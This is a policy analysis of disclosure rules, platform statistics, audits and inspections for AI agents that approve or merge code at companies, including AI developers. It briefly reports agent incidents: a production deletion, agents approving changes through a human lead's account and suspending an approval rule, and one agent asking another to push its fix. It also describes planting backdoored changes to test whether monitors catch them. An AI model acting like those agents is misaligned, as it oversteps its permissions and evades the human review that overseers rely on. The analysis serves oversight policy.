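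California's SB 53 requires a covered developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Letting an agent merge code into the systems that train or monitor a model could affect that risk. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). A company could meet the requirement by describing its general approach without saying who approves code.

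The law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model to third parties, so no report is due while only staff use the model. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*.

Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could describe agents' permissions, but the law exempts them from public records requests. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

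Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the threshold is high. An incident counts only if it involves death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would not qualify. The episode in which Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent to push its fix probably wouldn't either, since it asked openly on Slack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that even a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI fell outside the law. From January 2027 the state will publish yearly reports on critical incidents, but the details will be anonymised and combined.

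One provision of SB 53 could help more than its reporting duties. A large developer must comply with its own published framework and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. If a company wrote in its framework that a person approves every change to its monitoring systems, the state could hold it to that. The same provision gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Compliance would also be difficult to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify it and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments narrowed which workers the law protects when they report a danger, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The amendments left out contractors, who may well be the people running a company's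 infrastructure.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further on paper. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. That seems to cover an agent that reviews code for the next model.

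The code of practice asks for a description of the use, but a developer could give one without listing which accounts may merge or deploy. The reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A recital of the AI Act exempts an unreleased model from the duties on general-purpose models if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether writing and merging a product's code is "essential" in this sense.

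### Aggregate counts from platforms

GitHub could publish a monthly count of merged pull requests whose required approvals all came from AI. This would take little extra work, because GitHub already processes every approval and knows where administrators have turned on Copilot approvals. There is a precedent from a company that makes agents: Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, using methods designed to protect their privacy. GitHub could avoid exposing any one customer's practice by leaving out categories with only a few companies.

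A count of AI approvals on GitHub would be too low. StampHog approves changes through the shared workflow account, agents at Bashi AI approved them through the technical lead's account, and Anthropic has moved nearly all reviews of its main codebase off GitHub. GitHub could fix part of this by asking teams to declare which workflows let a model decide on approval. But GitHub also sells an AI approver, so outsiders could trust its totals only if it published its counting rules.

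Agent makers can see the commands their agents run, which code platforms can't. They could, for example, count commands that delete databases. But they often could not tell whether a database was live or a test copy, and customers may object to even automated analysis of their sessions.

### A standard disclosure

PostHog's two percentages show why companies need to report shares of the same total. A company could count all changes merged in a calendar quarter into any branch it releases software from, then sort them into four groups: approved by a person other than the author or the agent's user, approved only by the author or that user, approved only by AI, or approved by nobody. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so a company could not improve one figure by leaving out awkward changes. It would also report changed lines, since engineers can split a large change into several that qualify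 for AI approval. Finally, it would report the number of releases that no person started or approved and the number of agents that can change production.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes ways to measure how well the remaining oversight at AI developers works. Testers would plant flaws, such as a change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that got past both AI monitors and human reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions that a company reserves for people, and count how many the people rejected. This could expose an approver who accepts whatever an agent suggests, which a count of approvals cannot do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes similar tests in which an AI system is told to sabotage the work.

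A small test would give only a rough estimate of the share of flaws that get through. If three of 40 planted flaws got through, the observed rate would be 7.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the true rate would run from about 3 to 20 per cent. The testers would also need to choose flaws that resemble real ones, and a company that designs its own test could choose flaws that are easy to catch.

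The numbers also don't give readers a rule for when work should stop, because, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* objects, proposals of this kind set no level at which automation becomes excessive. Customers and researchers could still use the numbers to compare companies and follow changes over time. The same paper notes that Anthropic has already reported on its ability to oversee and intervene in its agents' work, and OpenAI on how often its agents need human intervention in tasks of different lengths. Cost is therefore a weak reason for these two companies, at least, not to publish more.

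Security is a better reason for a company to withhold this information. If a company reveals which changes an AI may approve, an attacker who has taken over an engineer's account knows how to write a malicious change that the AI will approve. PostHog accepts that risk and publishes StampHog's code, its limits of 500 lines and 20 files, and the list of words that send a change to a person. A company that considers this too dangerous could publish the share of changes its AI approves without publishing the rules. Similarly, the number of agents with write access to production is much less useful to an attacker than their names and the systems they can reach.

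Protecting trade secrets seems a weaker reason for companies to say nothing about approvals, since several have described their systems in detail to attract customers and engineers. It is a stronger reason when the figures would reveal how much of an AI developer's research is done by its own models, which competitors would like to know.

### Auditors and confidential inspection

Auditors already test how companies control changes, so reporting who may approve them would add little cost. A SOC 2 report would need only one sentence, saying which kinds of change, if any, can go ahead with only an AI's approval. The AICPA could ask for this in the revision it is now taking comments on. The sentence would describe the permitted process. To find out whether agents were also approving changes through people's accounts, the auditor would have to examine session transcripts as well as GitHub's records,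 which costs more. Normally, only customers would see the report.

An inspector bound by confidentiality could examine what the other proposals can't. The inspector would test a sample of the credentials that agents can access and compare the results with the company's own list. To protect the company's secrets, the public would get only short answers to fixed questions, such as whether any agent can delete production data without a person's approval.

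Such inspections would be expensive, and for a small company the cost could exceed the benefit. Thieves would value the inspector's notes, so it would be safer to keep them on the company's premises. An inspector would also miss changes made and reversed between visits. At Bashi AI, agents suspended an approval rule and restored it within ten seconds. An inspector therefore needs logs that cover the whole period since the last visit. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that state AI laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days by default, so an inspector who came once a quarter would find roughly a third of that quarter's transcripts.

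There may also be too few qualified inspectors. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The state has adopted what the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit limited to a model's behaviour would miss the permissions its developer gives it inside the company, so auditors would also have to examine the company's own repositories and production systems.
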